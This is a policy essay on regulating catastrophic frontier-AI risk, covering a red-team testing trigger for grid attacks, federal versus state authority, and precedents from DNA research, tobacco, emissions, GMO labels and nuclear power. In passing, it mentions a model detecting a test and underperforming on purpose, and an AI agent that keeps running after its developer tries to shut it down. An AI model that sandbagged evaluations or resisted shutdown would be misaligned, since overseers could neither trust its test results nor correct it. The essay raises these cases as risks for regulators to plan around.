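> (a) Every frontier developer shall publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and give the Testing Office access to its models.
>
> (b) Twice a year, the Office shall let each frontier model, with its safeguards off, make 20 attempts to take over a replica of an electric utility's network while professional defenders protect it. If a model succeeds at least 5 times, the Office shall repeat the 20 attempts. If the model again succeeds at least 5 times, the Office shall publish that finding within 30 days.
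>
> (c) Starting 90 days after a finding, no developer may release a new frontier model until an independent tester has tried to get past its safeguards and confirmed that they prevent such attacks.
>
> (d) Paragraph (c) lapses when two consecutive rounds of testing produce no new finding. It expires after four years in any case unless the legislature renews it.

Paragraph (b) requires a second set of attempts because a model can reach five successes in 20 attempts by luck. A model that would succeed 10 percent of the time in the long run has about a 4 percent chance of doing so. If the Office tested ten such models, there would be about a 36 percent chance that at least one would reach five successes. The second set reduces that chance to about 2 percent. A model that would succeed 40 percent of the time would still set off the trigger about 90 percent of the time.

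Paragraph (d) relies on tests because two years without an attack on the grid could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the rule worked. If the best models can no longer beat the defenders in tests, even with the models' safeguards off, there is much less reason to keep the rule. The four-year limit is a sunset clause, which forces legislators to reconsider the rule even if the Office does not.

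This trigger also has weaknesses. The replica and its defenders would have to keep up with real networks, or the test would become outdated, as the computing threshold does. A model might detect the test and underperform, in which case the finding would come too late. The legislature could add a successful attack on a real utility as a second trigger, but that trigger would apply only after people had lost electricity.

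Triggers are harder to write for the other two dangers. Nobody can test a model by having it help build a working biological weapon, so a trigger would have to rely on uplift trials that cover only some of the steps. For loss of control, a legislature could use a near miss as the trigger, such as an AI agent that is still running a day after its developer tried to shut it down.

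## Choosing the level of government

A rule that fits the evidence can still fail if the wrong level of government makes it. A state might require tests that it lacks the experts to evaluate, and Congress might pass the same rule years too late. The choice between federal and state law depends on how far the harm spreads, whether companies sell to one national market, who has the expertise, who can act soonest, how much people could learn from trying different rules, and what happens if the only regulator fails.

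### Harm that crosses state lines

The economist Wallace Oates proposed assigning each public task to the smallest jurisdiction that contains its costs and benefits. He explained in Resources' *Thinking About Environmental Federalism* that a small jurisdiction can fit its rules to local conditions. By contrast, a federal rule in 2000 cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water by 80 percent everywhere. Oates's *Environmental Federalism* notes that the annual cost per household was less than $1 in New York City but more than $300 in very small districts, where the money would have done far more good if spent on cancer screening. However, he wanted national standards for pollution that crosses state borders.

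*The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) also starts from a presumption in favor of the states. Its reasons are that people in different regions want different amounts of environmental protection, benefit from it differently and pay different prices for it. These reasons are weak for frontier AI. Developers sell the same model in Ohio and Oregon, and a safety plan costs about the same to write whichever state requires it. Ohioans may be more willing than Oregonians to risk a catastrophe, but Oregon can't choose a lower risk for itself if the catastrophe could start in Ohio.

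A spillover is a cost or benefit of one state's action, or inaction, that falls on people outside that state. The break-even formula shows how spillovers can distort a state's decision. Suppose a state would suffer a share s of the loss from a catastrophe and pay a share k of the cost of a rule. Legislators who cared only about their own residents would want the rule when

p > kC / (srL)

A state's break-even probability is the national one multiplied by k/s, where k is the state's share of the cost and s is its share of the loss. California has about 12 percent of the US population, so suppose it would suffer 12 percent of the loss but pay 30 percent of the cost, because so many developers are there. A $1 billion rule that breaks even nationally at 1 in 1,420 a year would then break even for California at about 1 in 570. A state with 4 percent of the loss and 1 percent of the cost would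 break even at 1 in 5,680. If each state considered only its own loss and cost, California would regulate too little and the other state too much.

Real legislators are less selfish than this, and California passed a frontier AI law despite its share of the cost. But Daniel Millimet's survey of pollution research, also called *Environmental Federalism*, found that localities tend to ignore the damage they do across their borders.

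Revesz considers spillovers a compelling reason for federal rules when states are unlikely to agree among themselves. Fifty states would struggle to agree on AI, since nobody could say in advance which state's lax law would cause a disaster, or how much the others should pay to prevent it. A federal law might not solve the problem, though. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air near the ground, so states could comply by letting factories build taller smokestacks that sent the pollution to neighboring states. In 1970 the country had two stacks higher than 500 feet, and by 1985 it had more than 180. A federal AI law could fail similarly if it covered only publicly released models, because developers might keep their riskiest models for internal use, and thieves could still steal them.

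### The race to the bottom

Supporters of federal environmental law traditionally argued that states would weaken their standards to attract companies until nobody had adequate protection. Revesz rejects this "race to the bottom" as a general reason for federal minimum standards. He points out that states competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and that people usually welcome competition among sellers.

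He supports this with a model that Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, each state chooses a tax on capital and an environmental standard. A tighter standard gives residents cleaner air but drives away some investment, which lowers their wages. Competing states tighten the standard until the value residents place on slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would lose for it, and that standard is also the best one for society.

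Revesz accepts that competition can go wrong when a company or a state has enough market power to affect the terms. But competition can then make standards too strict as easily as too lax, and overly strict standards would call for a federal maximum. Even if states did race to the bottom, a federal environmental standard might only move the competition to taxes or other regulation. There is also little historical evidence of such a race. Oates writes that three studies found no competitive weakening of standards after the Reagan administration returned many environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s.

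The Oates–Schwab result doesn't carry over to catastrophic AI risk, because it assumes that a state's pollution harms its own residents, and most victims of an AI disaster would live in other places. However, harm to people outside the state is a spillover, which would exist even if states never competed for companies. Revesz insists on separating the argument about spillovers from the argument about competition because they call for different federal laws.

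States have shown little sign of a race to the bottom in regulating frontier AI so far. Illinois added independent audits to the kinds of duties that California and New York had already imposed. A developer also can't avoid a state's law by moving its headquarters if the law applies to everyone who offers a model in that state.

### A national market and the largest states

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) concludes that the case for federal regulation is strongest for the development of AI models. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a model is expensive to build but cheap to supply to each additional customer, and that competing models are fairly similar. An industry like this benefits from one set of rules. They think states are better placed to regulate many uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions,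 because state governments know their local markets.

The burden that differing state rules place on a company depends on what the rules govern. Revesz distinguishes standards for a product from standards for how a company makes it. If states disagree about the product, a manufacturer may need several versions and lose the savings of mass production, but if they disagree only about how to make it, the manufacturer can still sell the same product everywhere. Requirements for safety plans and incident reports are of the second kind, so a company subject to three state laws may have to prepare three sets of paperwork, but it can still release a single model. If one state banned the release of a model that another allowed, the company could no longer offer that model nationwide.

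Keith reports that at a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is a real conflict and a good argument for coordination in child safety. The argument is much weaker for frontier AI laws because the transparency sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group.

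A large state can also make rules for the whole country without meaning to, because companies often follow its standard everywhere when a separate version for other states would cost more. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in 1995, after the state's car emission rules. It should be especially strong for AI, because a developer trains a model once and can publish one safety plan for everybody. Texans, for example, then share the benefits and drawbacks of a law made by California legislators they can't vote out. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in the newsletter Out of Control, criticizes people who seem content to let states set what is effectively federal AI policy.

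Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should override such a state only if the state's rule is unusual, flawed, and likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they saw no AI law meeting all three conditions. Colorado's came closest, but no other state had copied it, and Colorado has since replaced it. California's frontier law has now spread to two more large states, so it could well become the national standard. But few have shown that it is badly flawed, and OpenAI, which has to obey it, supports its main duties. So Congress has a reason to write a national version but little reason yet to forbid the state ones.

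### Expertise and classified information

The federal government has information that no state can get. Its scientists know which weapon-making techniques work, and its intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers can already do. A tester who lacks this information may not recognize a dangerous answer from a model. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that federal agencies can attract specialists more easily than states can.

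Bullock thinks AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the government may then have to regulate it heavily. He argues that only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to do so. Since an agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, he thinks Congress should start building it soon, before it knows whether the danger is real.

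Bullock uses the Illinois audits to illustrate the limits of state power. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit authority to define those standards, and developers choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Under a federal draft bill that he partly supports, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. He also complains that xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a bare, general safety plan.

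Some of these weaknesses come from the way states wrote their laws. Illinois could have let an agency write detailed rules, and New York gave its financial regulator some power to do so. A large technical staff is much harder for a state to acquire, although the law professor Peter Swire noted that many states eventually built large and sophisticated environmental agencies.

The federal government also has yet to build some of the expertise it is expected to have. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, and in 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the US government had a long way to go to match Britain's AI Security Institute. Whether this matters depends on the rule, because a state needs few experts to make a developer publish a safety plan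 but many to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The case for federal control is therefore strongest for testing and licensing rules, which also need the most evidence.

### Speed

States have passed three frontier AI laws in about ten months, while Congress has passed none. At the December panel, neither Utah Representative Doug Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to do something but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

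The president can act faster than any legislature. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised the controls under laws written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process, though he doesn't say whether the controls were wise. He expects the government to handle the next alarm the same way if Congress does nothing.

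A law passed quickly is useful only if lawmakers can correct it later, as Colorado's did with their AI Act. Bullock worries that a federal law would be harder to update because Congress passes so few laws, and that the country could be stuck for years with rules that were good enough for 2026. A federal law that blocked new state laws would make this problem worse.

### What a national harm implies for states

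The legal scholar Frazier argued in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025 that AI's threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal responsibility. Hardly anyone denies that a disaster that killed a million Americans would be a national one. That does not rule out state regulation of the risk, though people often conclude that it does.

The scale of the harm is a reason to prefer a good federal law to a good state law. Until Congress passes one, a state legislator has to choose between a state law and no law. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes this point in reply to Frazier and a co-author. It calls their choice between federal and state law a false one because there is almost no lasting federal AI law to prefer.

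A state law can be much weaker than a federal one and still be worth having. Suppose a federal rule would cost $1 billion a year and remove 10 percent of the risk of a disaster that killed a million people, while a state rule would cost $50 million a year and remove 2 percent. The federal rule would break even if the annual chance of the disaster were 1 in 1,420, and the state rule if it were 1 in 5,680. If the chance were actually 1 in 1,000, the federal rule would prevent more harm, but the state rule would still be worth adopting in the meantime.

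A state law can be worse than no law, but the size of the possible disaster is not evidence that it is. An opponent has to show what is wrong with that law.

State laws could make a good federal law less likely. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argued that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding different laws. That is probably true of a federal law that would override all the state laws. But state laws can also help Congress. Bullock found that the federal draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that in the past Congress was most likely to act once companies feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one.

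Bullock (2025), a lawyer, warns in *AI Federalism* that forbidding state laws first and promising a federal one later would remove much of the pressure on companies to accept a federal law. Companies already protected from state laws would have little reason to accept new federal duties in exchange for that protection. On this evidence, state frontier laws have so far made a federal one more likely.

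### Uncertainty and the number of regulators

If nobody knows which rule will work, it may help to try several. The classic statement of this idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to sell ice, and officials could refuse one if a town already had enough suppliers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the restriction, but Brandeis argued that a state should be free to "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*).

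In his 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, Justice Brandeis argued that a state could experiment with policy without risk to the rest of the country. His argument suited Oklahoma's ice trade unusually well. Ice was heavy and cheap and melted in transit, so the trade stayed local and a bad law would mostly hurt Oklahomans. An AI model, however, can reach every state within seconds. If one state's law is too lax, a disaster may strike its neighbors, and if it is too strict, developers may delay a model everywhere.

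States can still learn something useful. Oates doubts that Congress would have adopted its successful 1990 trading program for acid rain pollution if state and local governments had not tried emissions trading first. Similarly, Illinois may find out what an AI audit costs and whether auditors find problems that developers missed. But it can't find out how many catastrophes the audits prevent, because catastrophes are too rare and the audited companies sell the same models everywhere, so there are no states without audited models to compare against.

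Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent regulators working at the same time will come up with more ideas than a single regulator would. He would still have Congress set minimum standards for existential and cross-border risks. His argument depends on states trying different things, but the state laws on frontier AI are mostly copies of one another.

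Having several regulators also helps if one of them fails. A federal agency might be idle, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. It might also be too cautious. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall complaints that the federal drug and nuclear regulators have held back useful inventions. Or companies might capture it. Revesz points out that a few companies with a lot at stake can outlobby a large public in Washington as well as in a state capital. States sometimes resist such pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA asked him in May 2026 to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

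Suppose each regulator has a 40 percent chance of not acting. With three independent regulators instead of one, the chance that nobody acts falls from 40 percent to about 6 percent. In reality it would fall by less, because the same companies lobby all of them.

More regulators also mean more chances for one to overreact. If each of the 50 states had an independent 2 percent chance of passing a badly excessive rule, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Such a rule would hardly matter if it affected only one state, but if developers had to follow it everywhere, the most cautious legislature would set policy for the whole country.

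Uncertainty about AI risks is a reason to have several regulators for some rules and only one for others. Sending an incident report to three governments takes little more work than sending it to one, and the third can still notice a danger if the other two do nothing. Licensing and orders to halt a model suit a single regulator, because if several had these powers, one regulator's mistake could deprive everyone of the model. Developers also need to know whose order to obey in an emergency.

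### What companies, advocates and legislators want

OpenAI has changed its position on state laws but still seeks a single set of duties. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that these bodies could do tests that "a state simply cannot do," and warned that a liability regime could push startups out of California.

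His proposal would have let California use federal expertise without duplicating it. But a voluntary agreement may require less than a state law, and a developer might choose it for that reason.

By July 2026 OpenAI supported some state AI laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the laws in California, New York and Illinois and proposed "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. These matching laws would cover safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, while federal experts would test models for national security risks. Lehane still wanted Congress to pass a national law eventually.

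This would reduce conflicts between states and provide some protection while Congress delays. It would also give up most of the benefit of experimenting, since states that copy one another learn little. OpenAI would rather have states experiment in other areas, such as protecting young people and teaching people about AI. The plan could still be a good one even though it suits OpenAI, which already has to comply with the three laws.

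Fiefia would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, but he opposes broad preemption and objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." These positions are compatible, because someone can want Congress to regulate a risk without wanting to stop states from regulating it until Congress does. Bullock similarly thinks the federal government should ideally regulate most frontier development, but that Congress should take over from the states one narrow subject at a time, as it learns which state laws work.

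EPIC, a privacy group, wants Congress to lead by matching the strongest state protections. Butler thinks the courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law under ordinary preemption law. He also questioned whether federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI, and that doubt is a good reason to keep the states as a backup. Schruers wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, and said preemption "for its own sake" is not the goal. A strong federal minimum might satisfy both men if few states wanted to exceed it, but only Butler would accept it if many did.

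Schruers's trade group, CCIA, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

Cheaper contracts account for $39 billion of the total. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting. It assumes that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive, that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20 percent in the firms providing these services, and that the firms would pass all the savings on to the government. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of 3 percent.

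The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and assumes that the government will collect 17.3 percent of the extra output each year. It attributes the entire gain to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy if states could still regulate it. But Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when states were free to regulate AI. If preemption produced a fifth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. In another calculation, Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated no more than $269 billion.

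CCIA's cost estimate leaves out any harm that state laws prevent. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, and many of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier developers. Conflicting laws surely cost something, but the estimate is almost no help in deciding which level of government should regulate catastrophic risk.

### Three harms compared

The tests favor federal control most clearly for biological weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. States have more to contribute on cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to learn from and often hit utilities that states already regulate. Neither level has much expertise yet in loss of control over AI. The table shows which level each test favors.

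| Test | Cyberattack on a power grid | Biological attack | AI system that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the harm | Federal, because most large grids cross state lines | Federal, especially if the disease is contagious | Federal, though the system could also spread abroad |
| National market | Federal for rules on models, state for rules on local utilities | Federal for rules on models and on suppliers of DNA | Federal |
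| Expertise and secrets | Federal for knowledge of foreign hackers, though utilities and security firms also know a lot | Strongly federal, because the most useful details are secret | Neither, because most experts work for developers and research groups |
| Speed | State | State for reporting, but neither for reliable tests | State |
| Room to experiment | State, because small attacks provide regular evidence | Neither, because there are almost no attacks to learn from | State for incident reporting, because near misses already occur |
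| Failure of a single regulator | Both, because state utility regulators can act if a federal agency is idle | Both for reporting, but states can't replace secret federal tests | Both for reporting, but federal for an order to halt |

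## Checking the choice against earlier technologies

Americans have argued before about whether a new danger was real and which level of government should deal with it. Those disputes are a useful check on arguments about AI, but they are easy to misuse because anyone can find a precedent for a conclusion they already hold. Someone who thinks the fears about AI are exaggerated will mention genetically modified food, and someone who thinks companies are playing down the danger will mention cigarettes. The five cases below include gene splicing, where a feared harm proved small, and smoking, where governments neglected a real harm for years.

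| Case | What people knew when governments acted | Who acted first | What happened to state and local rules | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very little, and the work had hurt nobody | Scientists, then a federal funding agency and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts | They survived, because Congress passed no law | Cambridge still issues permits |
| Cigarettes | Thousands of studies linked smoking to disease | A federal agency, then states such as New York | Congress overrode them with a milder warning | Packs carry warnings that date from 1985 |
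| Vehicle emissions | Car exhaust caused the smog over Los Angeles | California | Congress overrode all of them except California's | Congress revoked three of California's waivers in 2025, and California sued |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk | Vermont | Congress overrode them | A weaker federal label applies |
| Nuclear power | Radiation was deadly, but nobody knew the chance of a major accident | The federal government | States lost control of safety but kept economic regulation and lawsuits | The same division remains |

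### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this idea into guidelines, which ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money.

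Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier work. On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the Cambridge City Council held a hearing at which Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein." In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on only the P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

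The council also appointed seven residents to study the question, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. According to a fiftieth-anniversary article in Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra local precautions. For example, the ordinance Cambridge adopted in early 1977 required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws.

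Members of Congress proposed bills to extend the federal rules to private laboratories but disagreed about whether to override stricter local rules. The debate "eventually ran out of steam," as Gizmodo puts it. Meanwhile, experiments gave reassuring results, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the decade. By the early 1980s, it had exempted most experiments.

The best evidence that the danger was small came after the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Far more laboratories then did the work with fewer precautions, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from it anywhere. Bob Neer, who helped write Cambridge's rules for private companies, says people came to realize that nature had been recombining DNA all along.

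Since the danger was small, it matters how much the local rules disrupted research and industry. The moratorium delayed some experiments for half a year, and the biologist Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory to New York because of the controversy. But the industry still came to Cambridge. The biotechnology company Biogen opened there in 1983, and 130 companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the settled rules helped attract them. He may be right, but companies also had good reason to come because Harvard and MIT were there.

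The ordinance has also been easy to keep up to date because the council does not need to vote whenever the science changes. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) takes its definition of recombinant DNA from outside guidelines, and any amendment to that definition counts as approved after 60 days unless the health commissioner acts.

Neer also remembers that residents took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt, because they reasoned that nobody would accept limits on harmless work. People make the same inference when an AI company restricts its own model. But the scientists at Asilomar were sincere, and most of the dangers they feared did not exist.

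Cambridge could regulate the risk from recombinant DNA research because the experiments took place in buildings the city could inspect, and the people most exposed lived nearby and could vote. People harmed by an AI model may live anywhere. Safety results also stayed relevant longer than they would for AI, because biologists in 1982 were still using many of the same bacteria as in 1976. Results from one AI model may not apply to its successor.

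### Cigarettes

By 1962, researchers had produced more than 7,000 publications on smoking and health, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). The tobacco companies had been preparing for such research since 1953, when they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, the firm's president, John Hill, thought a flat denial would look self-interested and advised the companies to demand more science instead. Brandt (2012) writes in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the campaign created a scientific controversy by drawing academics into conflicts of interest with the industry.

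In 1964 an advisory committee to the surgeon general concluded that smoking was dangerous enough to require action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then ordered every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases." New York passed a law in 1965, and other states were considering their own rules.

Congress intervened that July with a law that required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and prohibited any other required health warning on them. It also blocked required warnings in advertisements for about four years. According to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, the industry got the names of diseases removed from the warning and lobbied for the ban on state and local warnings. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes preemption as the concession needed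 to pass the law and says the companies came out ahead in the long run, partly because the label helped them defend against lawsuits by sick smokers.

The FTC, a federal agency, had written the stronger warning, and Congress overrode both the agency and the states, so this was not a case of federal experts correcting state amateurs. The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman that the industry deliberately sought such overrides because Congress was friendlier to it than the agencies were.

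Nobody knows how many lives the stronger warning would have saved. The FTC told Congress in 1967 that the mild warning had not affected smoking, and cigarette sales rose in the two months after it appeared, according to *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*. But two months of sales are weak evidence, and a more frightening label might also have failed.

In 1969 Congress strengthened the warning label, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, and rewrote the preemption clause for advertising. The 1965 clause had barred any requirement to include a "statement" about smoking and health in advertisements. The new one barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on advertising or promotion that was based on smoking and health. In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court decided that the 1965 wording had left smokers free to sue. It held that the 1969 wording stopped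 them from arguing that a company's advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but still let them sue for fraud, conspiracy or a broken promise.

Lawsuits over the clause continued for decades. In 2001 the Court used it to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains. In 2008 the Court voted five to four to allow a suit in which smokers accused a company of deceiving them about "light" cigarettes.

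The state lawsuits that survived forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, which a federal court used in 2006 when it ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law, according to *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022). State liability law therefore uncovered evidence the companies had hidden, although it took half a century.

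The federal cigarette warning has been very hard to improve. In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add color pictures of the effects of smoking. A court threw out the agency's first attempt because it violated the tobacco companies' freedom of speech. The second attempt, in 2020, survived that objection but ran into others. The FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* records that a court in Georgia set it aside in August 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a separate order postponing the rule. The statute listed nine warnings, and the FDA had written eleven. In the court's view, the agency's power to "adjust" the text did not include adding new warnings.

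American cigarette packs therefore still carry text warnings that took effect in 1985. The states can't require better ones, and the FDA hasn't managed to. Anyone drafting a federal ceiling for AI should expect the same difficulty in updating it, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes.

The comparison with tobacco works less well as a reason to distrust people who ask for evidence about AI. In 1965 the tobacco companies asked for proof that already existed in thousands of studies of sick and dead smokers, whereas the public record has little proof that a model can help terrorists build a biological weapon.

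### Vehicle emissions

California also acted on an observed harm. Residents of Los Angeles could see the smog and feel it in their eyes, and by the 1950s chemists had traced much of it to car exhaust. In the early 1960s the state set the country's first limits on vehicle emissions. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how carmakers opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor other states needed to copy.

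The carmakers changed their minds when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. In 1965 Congress gave federal officials the power to set national standards, and two years later it overrode the states' standards. Only California could ask for a waiver to keep its own, and the carmakers had found that they could accept two sets of standards but not more.

Congress later let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own. This kept the number of standards at two while still letting California try new ones first. It also left states more choice than a single standard would have, since they could pick between the two.

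A waiver lasts only as long as Congress tolerates it, though. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that revoked three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued. A state that accepts an exemption in a federal AI law would risk losing it in the same way.

California had two claims to special treatment on air pollution, its head start in regulation and its unusually bad smog. It could claim a head start on AI too, but not an unusually bad local problem, because a model that escapes its developer's control would be as much a problem for Ohio as for California. A state seeking an exemption would have to base its claim on its experience or on the large number of developers there.

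The carmakers' limit of two emission standards does not mean that AI companies can comply with at most two standards. A third disclosure law would add paperwork, but it would not require a new version of the product the way a third emission standard would. The carmakers' limit is a better guide to rules on what developers may release than to disclosure laws.

### Labels on genetically modified food

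Vermont's labeling law is the clearest example of a state rule that went against the evidence. In 2014 the state required food companies to label products made from genetically modified crops, although experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk. Some supporters thought that people should know what they were eating, which is a reason for a label even when the food is safe. Critics replied that a prominent label would suggest a danger that did not exist.

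Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the country's population, but food companies distribute the same packages across state lines, so its law threatened to change labels far beyond Vermont. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the companies worried even more that other states would copy the law. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws that would take effect once enough other states did the same, and about half the states were considering bills or ballot measures.

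Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect in July 2016. Before the end of the month, President Obama signed a federal law that barred states from requiring their own labels. Congress had been debating such bills for more than a year, so the response was a little slower than those dates suggest. Still, it shows that Congress can stop a single state from setting national policy, which should somewhat reassure people who fear that the most cautious state legislature will decide what every American can use.

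The food example is less reassuring about a state that is too lax. The food industry was united, had a lot to lose and could lobby Congress before a fixed deadline. If a state were too lenient toward an AI developer, the people at risk would be spread across the country, and most would not know they were at risk.

The federal standard that replaced Vermont's was much weaker. It let companies use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words. Federal law barred states from requiring labels immediately, but the federal standard did not become compulsory until January 2022, so for more than five years companies did not have to label at all. A frontier AI bill could create the same gap if it displaced state laws on the day of signing and left an agency to write the federal duties later.

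Genetically modified food and frontier AI models differ most in the evidence about their safety. By 2014 people had been eating genetically modified food for about twenty years, and researchers had looked for harm and not found it. Frontier models have no comparable record. They change every few months and have already been involved in real computer break-ins. Vermont's experience is a warning about rules that persist despite good evidence of safety, but there is no such evidence yet that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

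### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest of the five cases to catastrophic AI risk. The feared accident would be rare and enormous, and when Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, there was no record for estimating how likely such an accident was. Congress put a single federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of safety. In 1959 Congress let states take over the regulation of some less dangerous materials but kept the rest federal. The commission had advised that the technical questions were probably too complex for any state to handle in the foreseeable future.

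Minnesota tried to regulate radioactive discharges from nuclear plants, and the federal courts struck down its rules in the early 1970s. In 1977 Congress gave the states back some power over radioactive air pollution.

California took a different approach in 1976, when it stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the money. California argued that new nuclear plants were a bad investment because, without a disposal site, spent fuel would pile up and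 might force them to close. The Court accepted this explanation and upheld the law.

The utilities had reason to be suspicious, because the law had begun as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure with a similar moratorium that was openly about harm to Californians and their land. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and partly because a state could block new plants on economic grounds anyway. As a result, a state could impose a moratorium for economic reasons that it could not impose for safety reasons. The United States still has no permanent repository for high-level nuclear waste, so the condition that California set in 1976 remains unmet.

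A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether state law could be used to punish a nuclear company for injuring someone. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium from her employer's plant in 1974 and died that month in an unrelated car accident. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in damages and another $10 million to punish the company. The company argued that a penalty this large amounted to safety regulation. Five justices disagreed. They admitted a "tension" between keeping states out of safety and letting their juries punish unsafe conduct, but thought that Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

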